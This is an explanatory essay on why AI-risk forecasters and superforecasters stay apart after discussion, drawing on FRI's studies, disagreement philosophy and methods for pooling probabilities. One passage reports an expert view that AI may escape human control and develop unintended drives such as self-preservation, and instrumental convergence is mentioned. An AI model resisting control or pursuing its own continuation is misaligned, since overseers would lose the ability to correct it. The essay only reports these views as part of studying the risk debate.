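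Aumann's theorem suggests that people with the same priors who respect each other and exchange opinions should end up agreeing. People often still disagree after such exchanges, which could mean that their priors differ. But Aumann doesn't think this is conclusive, because people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors, such as the biases that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974.

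Aumann points out that trying to reconcile people's probabilities makes sense if they are indirectly exchanging information, but not if they have innately different priors. The priors in the 2023 study weren't innate. Superforecasters have spent years answering questions for which "nothing dramatic happens" is often the right forecast, and many AI safety researchers have spent years watching AI do things that critics had said were far off. Each group's priors may partly reflect that experience. If so, the experience is information in Harsanyi's sense, but it is very hard to convey in a forum post.

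Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why some people rely on long theoretical arguments and others on historical precedent. They suggest knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives as possible influences. LEAP's superforecasters moved toward the experts' view of AI's importance over nine months of shared news, but this doesn't settle the question either, because it could happen whether their priors came from experience or temperament.

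Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions fell into two clusters, which is another reason to think in terms of whole outlooks. In one, AI is a controllable tool. People who believed that future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to believe that anyone could turn off an AI that behaved badly, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. In the other, AI is an agent that may escape control, and it develops drives such as self-preservation that nobody intended.

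The 2023 skeptics also put more weight on AI remaining like a tool, with effects comparable to the internet's. If someone's overall view of AI shapes their answers to a dozen questions, changing one answer may not change that view much. But correlations can't show that the overall view came first. People might equally have decided that the risk was small and then adopted the beliefs that went with it. Field's sample was also fairly small and self-selected, since only about 10% of the 1,090 people invited took part.

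### Whose judgment counts

People can share someone's prior and still learn little from that person's forecast if they think the person reasons badly. In 2023, each group expected to learn most from a change of mind on its own side. For the median skeptic, learning whether superforecasters had become much more worried was worth 1.15% of a perfect answer, and learning whether alignment researchers had become less worried was worth nothing. For the median concerned participant, the same two pieces of information were worth 0.43% and 2.43%. The median skeptic therefore distrusted the other side's judgment more than the median concerned participant did.

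Gus, a skeptic, said the alignment researchers seemed to think very differently, so if their arguments didn't convince Gus now, a change in their opinion might not be a reason for Gus to change either. It would depend on why they had changed their minds.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable to give so little weight to an intelligent opponent. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the equal weight view, on which people should give an epistemic peer's conclusions the same weight as their own. A peer is roughly someone they would expect to be right as often as themselves when the two disagree. Elga's main argument is that rejecting this view leads to absurd results. Suppose two people at first think they are equally good at judging some kind of question, and then disagree a hundred times. If one of them favors their own answer each time, that person will conclude,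 without having checked any of the answers, that the other made most of the mistakes and is the worse judge.

One objection to equal weight is that it would force people to suspend judgment on almost every interesting question, because intelligent friends disagree about nearly all of them. Elga answers that people in such disputes rarely consider each other true peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann admires Beth's intelligence and knowledge but thinks she is wrong about many connected moral questions too. Ann therefore has no reason to think that Beth is as likely as she is to be right about abortion.

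Kelly (2006), in *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, takes the steadfast position that disagreement is not in itself a good reason for skepticism. Kelly finds it somewhat unsettling that many philosophers reject this thesis, but doesn't consider that a good reason to doubt it. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, gives disagreement a larger role. It usually calls for some revision, because it is evidence that a person may have made a mistake, but the original evidence still counts, so someone who assessed that evidence correctly can reasonably revise their view less than someone who didn't. When many independent peers disagree with a person, however, their opinions can outweigh almost everything else.

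If the 2023 participants had considered each other peers and followed the equal weight view, both groups would have ended near the same number, but their forecasts stayed far apart. Their behavior fits Elga's account of Ann and Beth better, because they also disagreed about connected questions, such as whether AIs would develop dangerous goals and how quickly new technology spreads. It also fits Kelly's view, if each side believed that it had read the evidence correctly. But two people can both believe this when at most one of them is right, so a forecaster can't use Kelly's view to tell whether their own reading is the correct one.

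Unlike Ann and Beth, forecasters have made some predictions that can already be checked. The two groups' similar accuracy on the XPT's early questions gives each some reason to treat the other as a peer, at least on short-range questions. It is weaker evidence about 2100, because each side can say that the other's short-range record doesn't carry over. Counting the people on each side doesn't help much either, because the superforecasters had often discussed forecasts with each other and many of the concerned participants came through one movement's contacts. Eleven people who agree may therefore represent far fewer than eleven independent opinions.

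People also give too little weight to advice on much less contentious questions. In a typical psychology experiment, a person estimates some quantity, such as the year of a historical event, then sees someone else's estimate and answers again. Psychologists measure how far the person moves as a share of the distance to the advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

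When two people are equally good judges, moving halfway toward the other's view is usually the best policy. On average, people move only about 20% to 40% of the way, and many don't move at all. Part of the reason is probably that they know their own reasons better than the other person's.

The groups' medians can be put into the same formula, treating the other side's initial median as the advice.

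| Group | Movement toward the other side, in percentage points | Movement toward the other side, in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 (extinction by 2100) | 55% | 28% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | −2% | −11% |
| Concerned group, 2023 (existential catastrophe by 2100) | 20% | 5% |
| Skeptics, 2023 | Less than 0.1% | 3% |

Only the AI experts in 2022 clearly moved as far as people usually do in advice experiments. The concerned group reached the bottom of the normal range in percentage points but fell well short of it in log odds. Some of this movement came from news, so the comparison overstates the effect of discussion. It is also a little unfair to the forecasters, because most of the 2023 participants already knew roughly what the other side believed, whereas a stranger's guess about a date is new information to someone who has barely thought about it.

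*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a simpler reason from scholars who took part in such collaborations in their own fields. Those whose beliefs hadn't shifted cited strong evidence for their original hypothesis.

### What an argument can add

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the groups barely changed their minds partly because they didn't get much new evidence about the future of AI from talking and reading comments online. An ideal reasoner learns nothing from an argument that uses only facts they already know, because they have already worked out everything that follows from them. Real people haven't, so an argument can still show them something they missed, as sometimes happened in the 2022 tournament. But once they have heard the main arguments, more discussion stops changing their minds in this way.

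Discussion is less likely to persuade people who distrust the kind of argument being made. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Gus had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to conclude that people should treat them very skeptically. Blake thought that theories usually fail when tested against reality, unless they have a firm basis in something like mathematics. Blake also quoted a researcher who observed that most fields can test their arguments by experiment or with formal mathematics, but that neither was available for AI risk.

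The concerned participants saw some merit in this. Stella acknowledged that arguments with many steps and vague concepts such as "intelligence" are often wrong. But Wesley didn't think the basic case was complicated. In his view, people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. The sides therefore disagreed about both how many steps the argument had and how much to trust an argument with many steps.

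Their forecasts about a theoretical solution to alignment show the difference most clearly. Both groups' median forecast was a 5% chance of such a solution by 2030. The concerned group's median risk forecast was 2% if the solution appeared and about 24% if it didn't, while the skeptics' median was 0.1% either way. However, a panel chosen by the concerned side would decide whether the solution counted, so some skeptics may have doubted the panel's judgment more than the value of a solution.

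Conversation can change minds when one side has relevant facts that the other lacks. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. The AI gave them evidence that addressed their reasons for believing it, and their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. The AI could cite facts that bore directly on these disputes because they were about past events, but nobody in 2023 could cite comparable facts about 2100.

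A survey at Harvard suggests that arguments about AI risk can also shift the views of people who haven't heard them before. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a public event that month. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions afterward.

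Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys and could be matched. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

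| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The event lasted about an hour, so news can't explain the change, though it might in FRI's studies. The groups also started with similar estimates, so having more room to rise doesn't explain why the newcomers moved more. The most natural explanation is that people respond to arguments when they haven't heard them before.

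The result for experts is much less certain. Even if each of the ten experts had been as likely to go up as the people who knew "a great deal", there was about an 8% chance that none would. The experts were also self-described, and they rated their familiarity only after the event. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better placed to engage with the counterarguments, but only two of them moved, so there isn't much to explain.

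The survey has other weaknesses as a test of persuasion. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Some people may have raised their answers because they felt they were expected to, though the survey was anonymous. Nobody asked them again a month later to see whether the changes had lasted. Soares, whose arguments the event presented, was one of the two researchers. The audience heard mainly one side's case, so a general rise is less surprising than it would be after a balanced debate.

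Even so, the pattern helps explain why FRI's long exercises changed forecasts so little. Many of the 2023 skeptics had met the main arguments in the tournament the year before, so some of them may have changed their views, if they changed them at all, before FRI recorded their first forecast in the new study.

Field is more hopeful and suggests, based on the survey of AI experts, that explaining the basic concepts of AI safety would help. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with these concepts, and 63% of the whole sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Explaining the concepts might help experts who don't know them, but people may also read about AI safety because they are already worried. The 2023 skeptics learned about instrumental convergence and could explain it, but still gave it little weight because nobody had yet demonstrated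 it in a real system.

### Loyalty, reputation and candor

The agreement theorem also assumes that people report what they believe and weigh the evidence impartially. In the conversation Aumann recounts, Tversky suggested that people may disregard information they find unpleasant or that conflicts with what they already think. Both sides in the AI dispute had reasons to do this. Someone who has built a career on preventing an AI catastrophe would find it awkward to conclude that the danger was tiny. Superforecasters have a reputation for resisting dramatic predictions and might feel foolish endorsing one.

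Conceding to an opponent may also be embarrassing. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people debated either another person or an AI without being told which. Those who believed their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving toward the opponent's view than those who believed it was a person. This could mean people find it easier to concede to a machine. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 83%, and the causation may be reversed, since people who had just lost an argument may have preferred to think they had lost to an AI.

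Some of the 2023 results are hard to explain by loyalty alone. Six of the eleven concerned participants moved toward the skeptics, and members of the same group disagreed about whether transformative growth would be good or bad news. People answering out of loyalty to their group would probably have agreed with each other more. But they might have been loyal only on the headline forecast, which everyone knew was the subject of the dispute, and felt free to differ on everything else.

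FRI's studies can't distinguish between these possibilities. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning and social incentives as open questions, but they didn't design the project to measure either. A better test would randomly assign some participants to give their final forecasts in secret and others in front of their own side. If the secret forecasts were closer to the opposing side's, that would be evidence of social pressure. The test would still miss motivated reasoning in people who sincerely believed their own forecasts.

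### Mechanisms and forecasts, or values

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found little sign that the dispute about existential risk from AI is about values, such as how much progress is worth or whose interests matter. The study examined 493 episodes, released between 2018 and March 2026, of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series that often covers science and technology. It used several language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones.

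They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, which gave 7,526 pairs on existential risk, and looked for the points where the arguments conflicted. They called a disagreement a root if it would remain after the others were resolved.

| Subject of the root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 47.8% |
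| What is true now | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% | 6.7% |

The few remaining disagreements were about definitions. The method doesn't always produce this pattern. In the debate about AI companionship, about a third of the disagreements were about values, such as whether a relationship with an AI can be as good as one with a person.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks that people can manage the risks, while Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could make failures recoverable. Another disagreement is whether people can develop countermeasures in time, as they usually have with new technologies, when the danger allows no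 second chance.

The dispute about jobs, which is closer to the question of acceleration, was over whether earlier technologies are a good guide to the effects of AI. Optimists argued that these had destroyed jobs and created others. Some pessimists answered that AI can do cognitive work itself, so the old pattern won't repeat. The economists who expected modest growth from rapid AI progress in 2026 relied on similar precedents, electricity and personal computers.

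The podcast study covers many more people than FRI's and spans several years, but most of the paired speakers never met, and a conversation might have cleared up some of their differences or revealed new ones. Language models did most of the classification. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but they reviewed only the extraction of arguments, not the sorting of disagreements into types. Guests may also keep their values to themselves. Koçak and colleagues tried to recover unstated premises and found that speakers had left 42.5% of their value judgments implicit, so the study could still have missed some.

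The 2023 participants' written comments also suggest that they had similar values. Several skeptics found their own forecasts worryingly high. Gus considered a 1% risk high. Another skeptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, since both were far too high.

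## How to combine forecasts that stay apart

People who use forecasts often want a single probability, even when the forecasters disagree. In FRI's 2023 study, the concerned group's median probability of transformative growth by 2070 was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%. Standard methods of combining these two numbers give answers from 22.5% down to 1.5%. Each method is right under some explanation of why the groups disagree, so choosing a method also means assuming an explanation. When forecasters start from different assumptions, no method is clearly right, and readers usually learn more from both figures than from any blend.

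### Four ways to get one number

The mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by how many there are:

mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the mean is correct when only one of the forecasts applies and nobody knows which. In its example, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the chance is 55%. Similarly, someone who thinks the concerned group and the skeptics are equally likely to have the right picture of the economy should put transformative growth at 22.5%. Someone who trusts one group more can use a weighted mean, weighting each group's forecast by the probability that its picture is right.

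The median is the middle forecast, or the mean of the middle two if the number of forecasts is even. It works well when most forecasts cluster around one value and a few are far from it, perhaps because someone misread the question, since the distance of those few doesn't affect the median. With only two forecasts, the median is the same as the mean.

The geometric mean of odds, which FRI used to pool two people's probabilities for a crux, is the *n*th root of all the forecasters' odds multiplied together:

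pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), where *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*)

The growth forecasts of 43% and 2% have odds of 0.754 (0.43/0.57) and 0.0204 (0.02/0.98). The product of these odds is 0.0154, and its square root is 0.124, which is a probability of 11.0%. This is the same as averaging the forecasters' log odds, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls perhaps the most natural way to think about the method. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets it as averaging evidence. If everyone started at 50%, each person's log odds measure the total strength of that person's evidence, and the pooled figure reflects the average strength. Tammet and colleagues find that this method is exactly right when all the forecasters have the same evidence. It is also right when two forecasters have separate evidence but both report log odds twice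 as large as they should be.

Extremizing means pushing a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by multiplying the average log odds by a number γ greater than 1:

pooled log odds = γ × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / *n*

For two forecasters, setting γ to 2 is the same as multiplying their odds. This gives the correct combined odds if both started at 50%, reasoned correctly, and had independent evidence.

| Method | Result for 43% and 2% | When it makes sense |
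|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.5% | One group is right, and each is equally likely to be |
| Geometric mean of odds | 11.0% | Both have the same evidence |
| Extremizing, γ = 1.5 | 4.2% | Both started at 50% and have partly separate evidence |
| Extremizing, γ = 2 | 1.5% | Both started at 50% and have entirely separate evidence |

The last result is lower than either group's forecast. Under its assumptions, even the concerned group's 43% is slight evidence against transformative growth, because it is below 50%.

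Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two forecasts, the mean, the geometric mean of odds and the product of the odds always fall on the same side of 50%. The choice between them therefore doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether an event is more likely than not, but it matters a lot for decisions that depend on other thresholds. Suppose a government could prepare for transformative growth at a cost equal to 15% of what the preparation would save if the growth came. It should go ahead if the probability is 22.5%, but not if it is 11%.

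### A median that nobody held

The results also depend on who is on the panel. The 2023 study had 22 forecasts of transformative growth, so the pooled median is the mean of the 11th and 12th highest. Because the two groups' ranges didn't overlap, these are the concerned group's lowest forecast, 15%, and the skeptics' highest, 11.2%. The pooled median is therefore 13.1%, although nobody gave a forecast between 11.2% and 15%.

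If FRI had recruited one more skeptic and one fewer concerned participant, the two middle answers would both have come from skeptics, and the median would have been 11.2% or less. With one more concerned participant and one fewer skeptic, the median would have been 15% or more.

| Panel | Pooled median | Pooled mean |
|---|---|---|
| 12 concerned, 10 skeptics | 15% or more | About 24% |
| 11 concerned, 11 skeptics | 13.1% | About 22% |
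| 10 concerned, 12 skeptics | 11.2% or less | About 20% |

The table assumes that any new participant's forecast falls within their group's existing range. Its means are calculated from the group means that Rosenberg and colleagues report, 41.6% and 2.7%. Each swap changes the pooled mean by less than two points, but the pooled mean also depends on FRI's decision to recruit eleven people for each group. FRI chose equal numbers so that the two sides could argue, not because it thought they were equally likely to be right.

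In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters outnumbered AI experts by more than three to one on the question about AI extinction, so a pooled median would mostly reflect the superforecasters' views. The choice of experts matters as much as their number. Ezra Karger says in the interview Rodriguez and Harris published that the tournament's AI experts gave a 25% chance of world growth above 15% in some year before 2100. The concerned group in 2023 gave 43%, even though its deadline was 30 years earlier. The tournament's superforecasters gave 2% to 3%, close to the 2023 skeptics' forecast.

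Another weakness of the geometric mean of odds is that a few tiny forecasts can drag it down. For the participants' final forecasts of existential catastrophe from AI, the mean is 11.9%, the median is 2.2% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.2%. Two skeptics answered 0.0001%. If both had answered 0.12%, the skeptics' median, the mean and median would hardly have changed, but the geometric mean of odds would have given 2.2%.

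### When separate information justifies extremizing

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, use a coin example to explain the case for extremizing. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two forecasters each see it come up heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster's odds that it was picked go from 1 to 2, a probability of 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the best combined forecast is still 2/3. If they watched different flips, the odds double again to 4, and the best combined forecast is 4/5. Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so the best combined forecast depends on whether they saw the same flip.

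An average is therefore too close to 50% when forecasters have separate information, even if each of them is well calibrated, so that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Satopää and colleagues cite research that found extremizing improved pooled forecasts of international events. The less the forecasters' information overlaps, the more extremizing the average needs. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), it needs little when the forecasters collaborate closely and a lot when the forecasts come from widely different sources. After eight weeks of discussion, the 2023 participants probably had little separate information left to combine.

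A bigger obstacle is that Satopää and colleagues attribute every difference between forecasters to a difference in information. In their model, everyone starts from the same probabilities, but the 2023 groups seem to have had different priors. In the coin example, this would be like one forecaster thinking that half of the coins in the basket are two-headed and the other thinking that one in 50 is. If both saw the same flip come up heads, the first would put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 67% and the second at 3.9%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 22%, and multiplying their odds gives 7.5%. But neither has seen anything that the other hasn't, so no extra evidence justifies going from 22% to 7.5%.

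Tammet and colleagues give a formula for multiplying odds when two forecasters share a prior π other than 50%. It removes one copy of the prior, which would otherwise count twice:

pooled odds = *o*₁ × *o*₂ × (1 − π)/π

| Prior that both groups supposedly shared | Pooled forecast from 43% and 2% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% |
| 11% | 11% |
| 2% | 43% |
| 1% | 60% |

If the shared prior was 2%, the skeptics found no evidence either way, so the combined forecast equals the concerned group's. If it was 1%, both groups found evidence for transformative growth, so the combined forecast is higher than either group's. The combined forecast therefore depends on the prior, and the two groups would not have agreed on one.

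Extremizing can also do harm when it is the wrong method. Tammet and colleagues simulated a bettor whose wealth grows fastest when the pooled probabilities are accurate. When the forecasters had independent evidence, the wealth of a bettor who used the mean grew about a fifth more slowly than it could have. When only one of the forecasts applied, a bettor who multiplied the odds lost money and did worse than one who answered 50% every time. These results come from simulations, but they are a reason not to extremize without some evidence that the forecasters know different things.

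### Weighting by track record

Weighting groups by their past accuracy would not clearly favor superforecasters or experts, because the two were about equally accurate on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public were much less accurate, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

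The experts did better on the AI questions. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and QuALITY is a reading comprehension test.

| AI outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
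| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent tests, someone who initially trusted the groups equally and updated by Bayes' rule would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But better language models contributed to all four outcomes, so they are closer to a single test, which would favor the experts by about 3 to 1. Weighting the 2023 growth forecasts 3 to 1 toward the experts would give a mean of about 33%.

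That calculation favors the experts too much, because it assumes that people who forecast benchmarks better also forecast growth decades ahead better. FRI looked for a link between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-term risks, and every correlation was close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants weren't consistently more or less worried than the rest. FRI tested this only for risk, but nobody has shown a link for growth either. The 2022 experts were also different people from the concerned group of 2023.

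The climate technology results are another reason for caution. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about technology in their own fields, and in AI that optimism happened to be justified.

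These questions also didn't test very well whether forecasters can predict a break in a trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. FRI explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. Someone who always expects continuity will do well on such questions, but the dispute about acceleration is about whether AI will break with past trends.

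The results support pooling in general. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though it was no more accurate than assuming that trends continue. But pooling can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as both groups' optimism about the price of hydrogen. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) likewise treats shared bias and lack of independence as the main threats to the accuracy of an averaged judgment.

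### Whether to favor experts on AI

One reason to favor AI experts, Karger told Rodriguez, is that AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier may understand it. He expected both groups' forecasts for the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024 to be too low, with the superforecasters' $35 million further off than the experts' $65 million.

Evidence from outside FRI supports this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, compared forecasts of AI benchmark scores. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. Superforecasters recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind were furthest off, while Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Steinhardt's accuracy suggests that knowledge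 of machine learning helped, though the Metaculus crowd also did well and was not a panel of specialists.

On the other side, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that subject experts are often poor forecasters even in their own areas. This doesn't clearly favor superforecasters, because the paper also notes that superforecasting skill in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to another. The 2022 record may also be out of date, because superforecasters on FRI's repeated panel have since moved toward the experts' view of AI's importance. A correction for their past pessimism could now be too large.

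We also don't know how well either panel represents its group. Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told Karger they weren't interested because they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers. If many people declined for these reasons, the panels had too few of the most worried experts and the least worried superforecasters, and the true gap between the groups would be wider than the measured one.

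Giving experts modestly more weight seems reasonable for questions about AI capabilities in the next few years. For growth by 2070, knowing machine learning may matter less than understanding how economies absorb new technology, and neither record tests that. When asked which group to trust, Karger avoids choosing and warns against assuming that the truth lies between their forecasts.

### Whether to let people talk first

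Averages are accurate partly because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, but discussion may lead everyone to make the same mistake. *Collective Intelligence in Humans* (2012) describes research by Lorenz and colleagues, who found that even slight social influence made people's estimates more alike without making the group more accurate. People also became more confident without good reason.

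A small example of this influence comes from 2023, when a skeptic quoted by Rosenberg and colleagues doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher, citing "wisdom of the crowds". This may have been sensible for the skeptic, but an analyst who then pools everyone's forecasts will count the crowd's opinion twice.

But other researchers have found that discussion helps. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017), members of a large crowd split into small groups, and each group discussed the questions and agreed on answers. The average of the groups' answers was substantially more accurate than the average of everyone's original answers. The groups stayed independent even though people within them influenced each other, so the groups' errors could still cancel out.

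The effect of discussion on a group's average estimate also depends on how evenly influence is spread. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) reviews experiments with contradictory results and concludes that communication should reliably improve the average when everyone has equal influence. When a few people have much more influence, the effect depends on what the group believed before it talked. For example, if a group's average estimate is 30 and the correct answer is 20, an influential member who says 10 will pull the average toward the correct answer, at least at first, while one who says 50 will pull it away.

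The 2022 tournament met these standards only in part. Separate teams preserved some independence until the last stage, but AI experts were a minority who may have had less influence. We can't tell whether the discussions made forecasts more accurate. The short-run questions could have shown this, but Karger says too few people answered them at the start for a good comparison with the final forecasts.

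Future studies could avoid this problem by recording everyone's private forecasts before and after any discussion, then scoring both sets once the outcomes are known. Until someone does that for questions about AI, publishing both sets is safer. The later forecasts may reflect facts that people learned from each other, while the earlier ones are better for judging how many independent opinions the panel contained.

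### Reporting the disagreement

The simplest alternative to pooling is to report the groups separately and say how researchers chose them. For the 2023 question, that means reporting 43% among eleven people FRI recruited because they were worried about AI, and 2% among eleven it recruited because they weren't. Readers can then see the two clusters of opinion, which a pooled figure of 13% or 22% would hide.

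Researchers can also publish everyone's answers. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for the 2023 cruxes in *adversarial-collab*, an online repository. It lists each participant under an alias, with their probability for each crux and their forecast of the risk of extinction from AI with and without assuming the crux happens. Anyone can apply a different pooling rule or leave out particular people. Participants revised their risk forecasts during the study, so the same person can have different risk forecasts for different cruxes, and an analyst must decide which to use.

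Pooling is much less controversial where the groups agree. The 2023 groups gave 88% and 90% chances of powerful AI by 2100. Both the mean and the geometric mean of odds give 89%, so the choice of method hardly matters. A report could give that one figure and then describe how the groups disagree about what such AI would do. However, agreement on a number can hide disagreement about its meaning. Karger suspects that the two sides may have had different ideas of how advanced AI would be when it met the definition.

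Forecasters may instead agree about the consequences. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who put the chance of AGI at 99% and 1% but both think AGI would bring a 60% chance of catastrophe. An analyst can report 60% as their shared conditional forecast without deciding who is right about AGI.

Analysts should be careful about averaging forecasters' probabilities for each step and then multiplying the averages. Suppose one forecaster gives advanced AI a 90% chance and very fast growth a 50% chance if it arrives, while another gives 10% for both. If neither expects such growth without advanced AI, their overall forecasts are 45% and 1%, with a mean of 23%. Averaging each step first gives 50% and 30%, which multiply to 15%. The second method ignores that the forecaster who thinks advanced AI is more likely also expects it to have larger effects.

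Many decisions don't require pooling the forecasts. Karger advises checking whether a conclusion holds under both groups' forecasts. If it does, people can act on it without deciding whom to trust, and if it doesn't, they should be less confident in it. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* used the tournament's forecasts to study whether faster science is worth the dangers it may bring, and Rodriguez says the results changed greatly depending on which group's forecasts Clancy used.

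The earlier example of a government preparing for transformative growth shows how this check works. A preparation that costs less than 2% of what it would save is worthwhile by either group's forecast. One that costs more than 43% isn't worthwhile by either. Between those limits, the government has to decide how much it trusts each group, but it may not need an exact answer. If the cost is 15% of the savings, the preparation is worthwhile when the weighted mean of the forecasts exceeds 15%:

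*w* × 43% + (1 − *w*) × 2% > 15%

This holds when *w*, the weight on the concerned group, is above about 32%, so officials who disagree about whether it should be 40% or 70% can still agree to prepare.

This check is less reliable if the range of forecasts is too narrow. Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on the AI benchmarks, so a plan that works at 2% and at 43% should also be tested at a higher figure.
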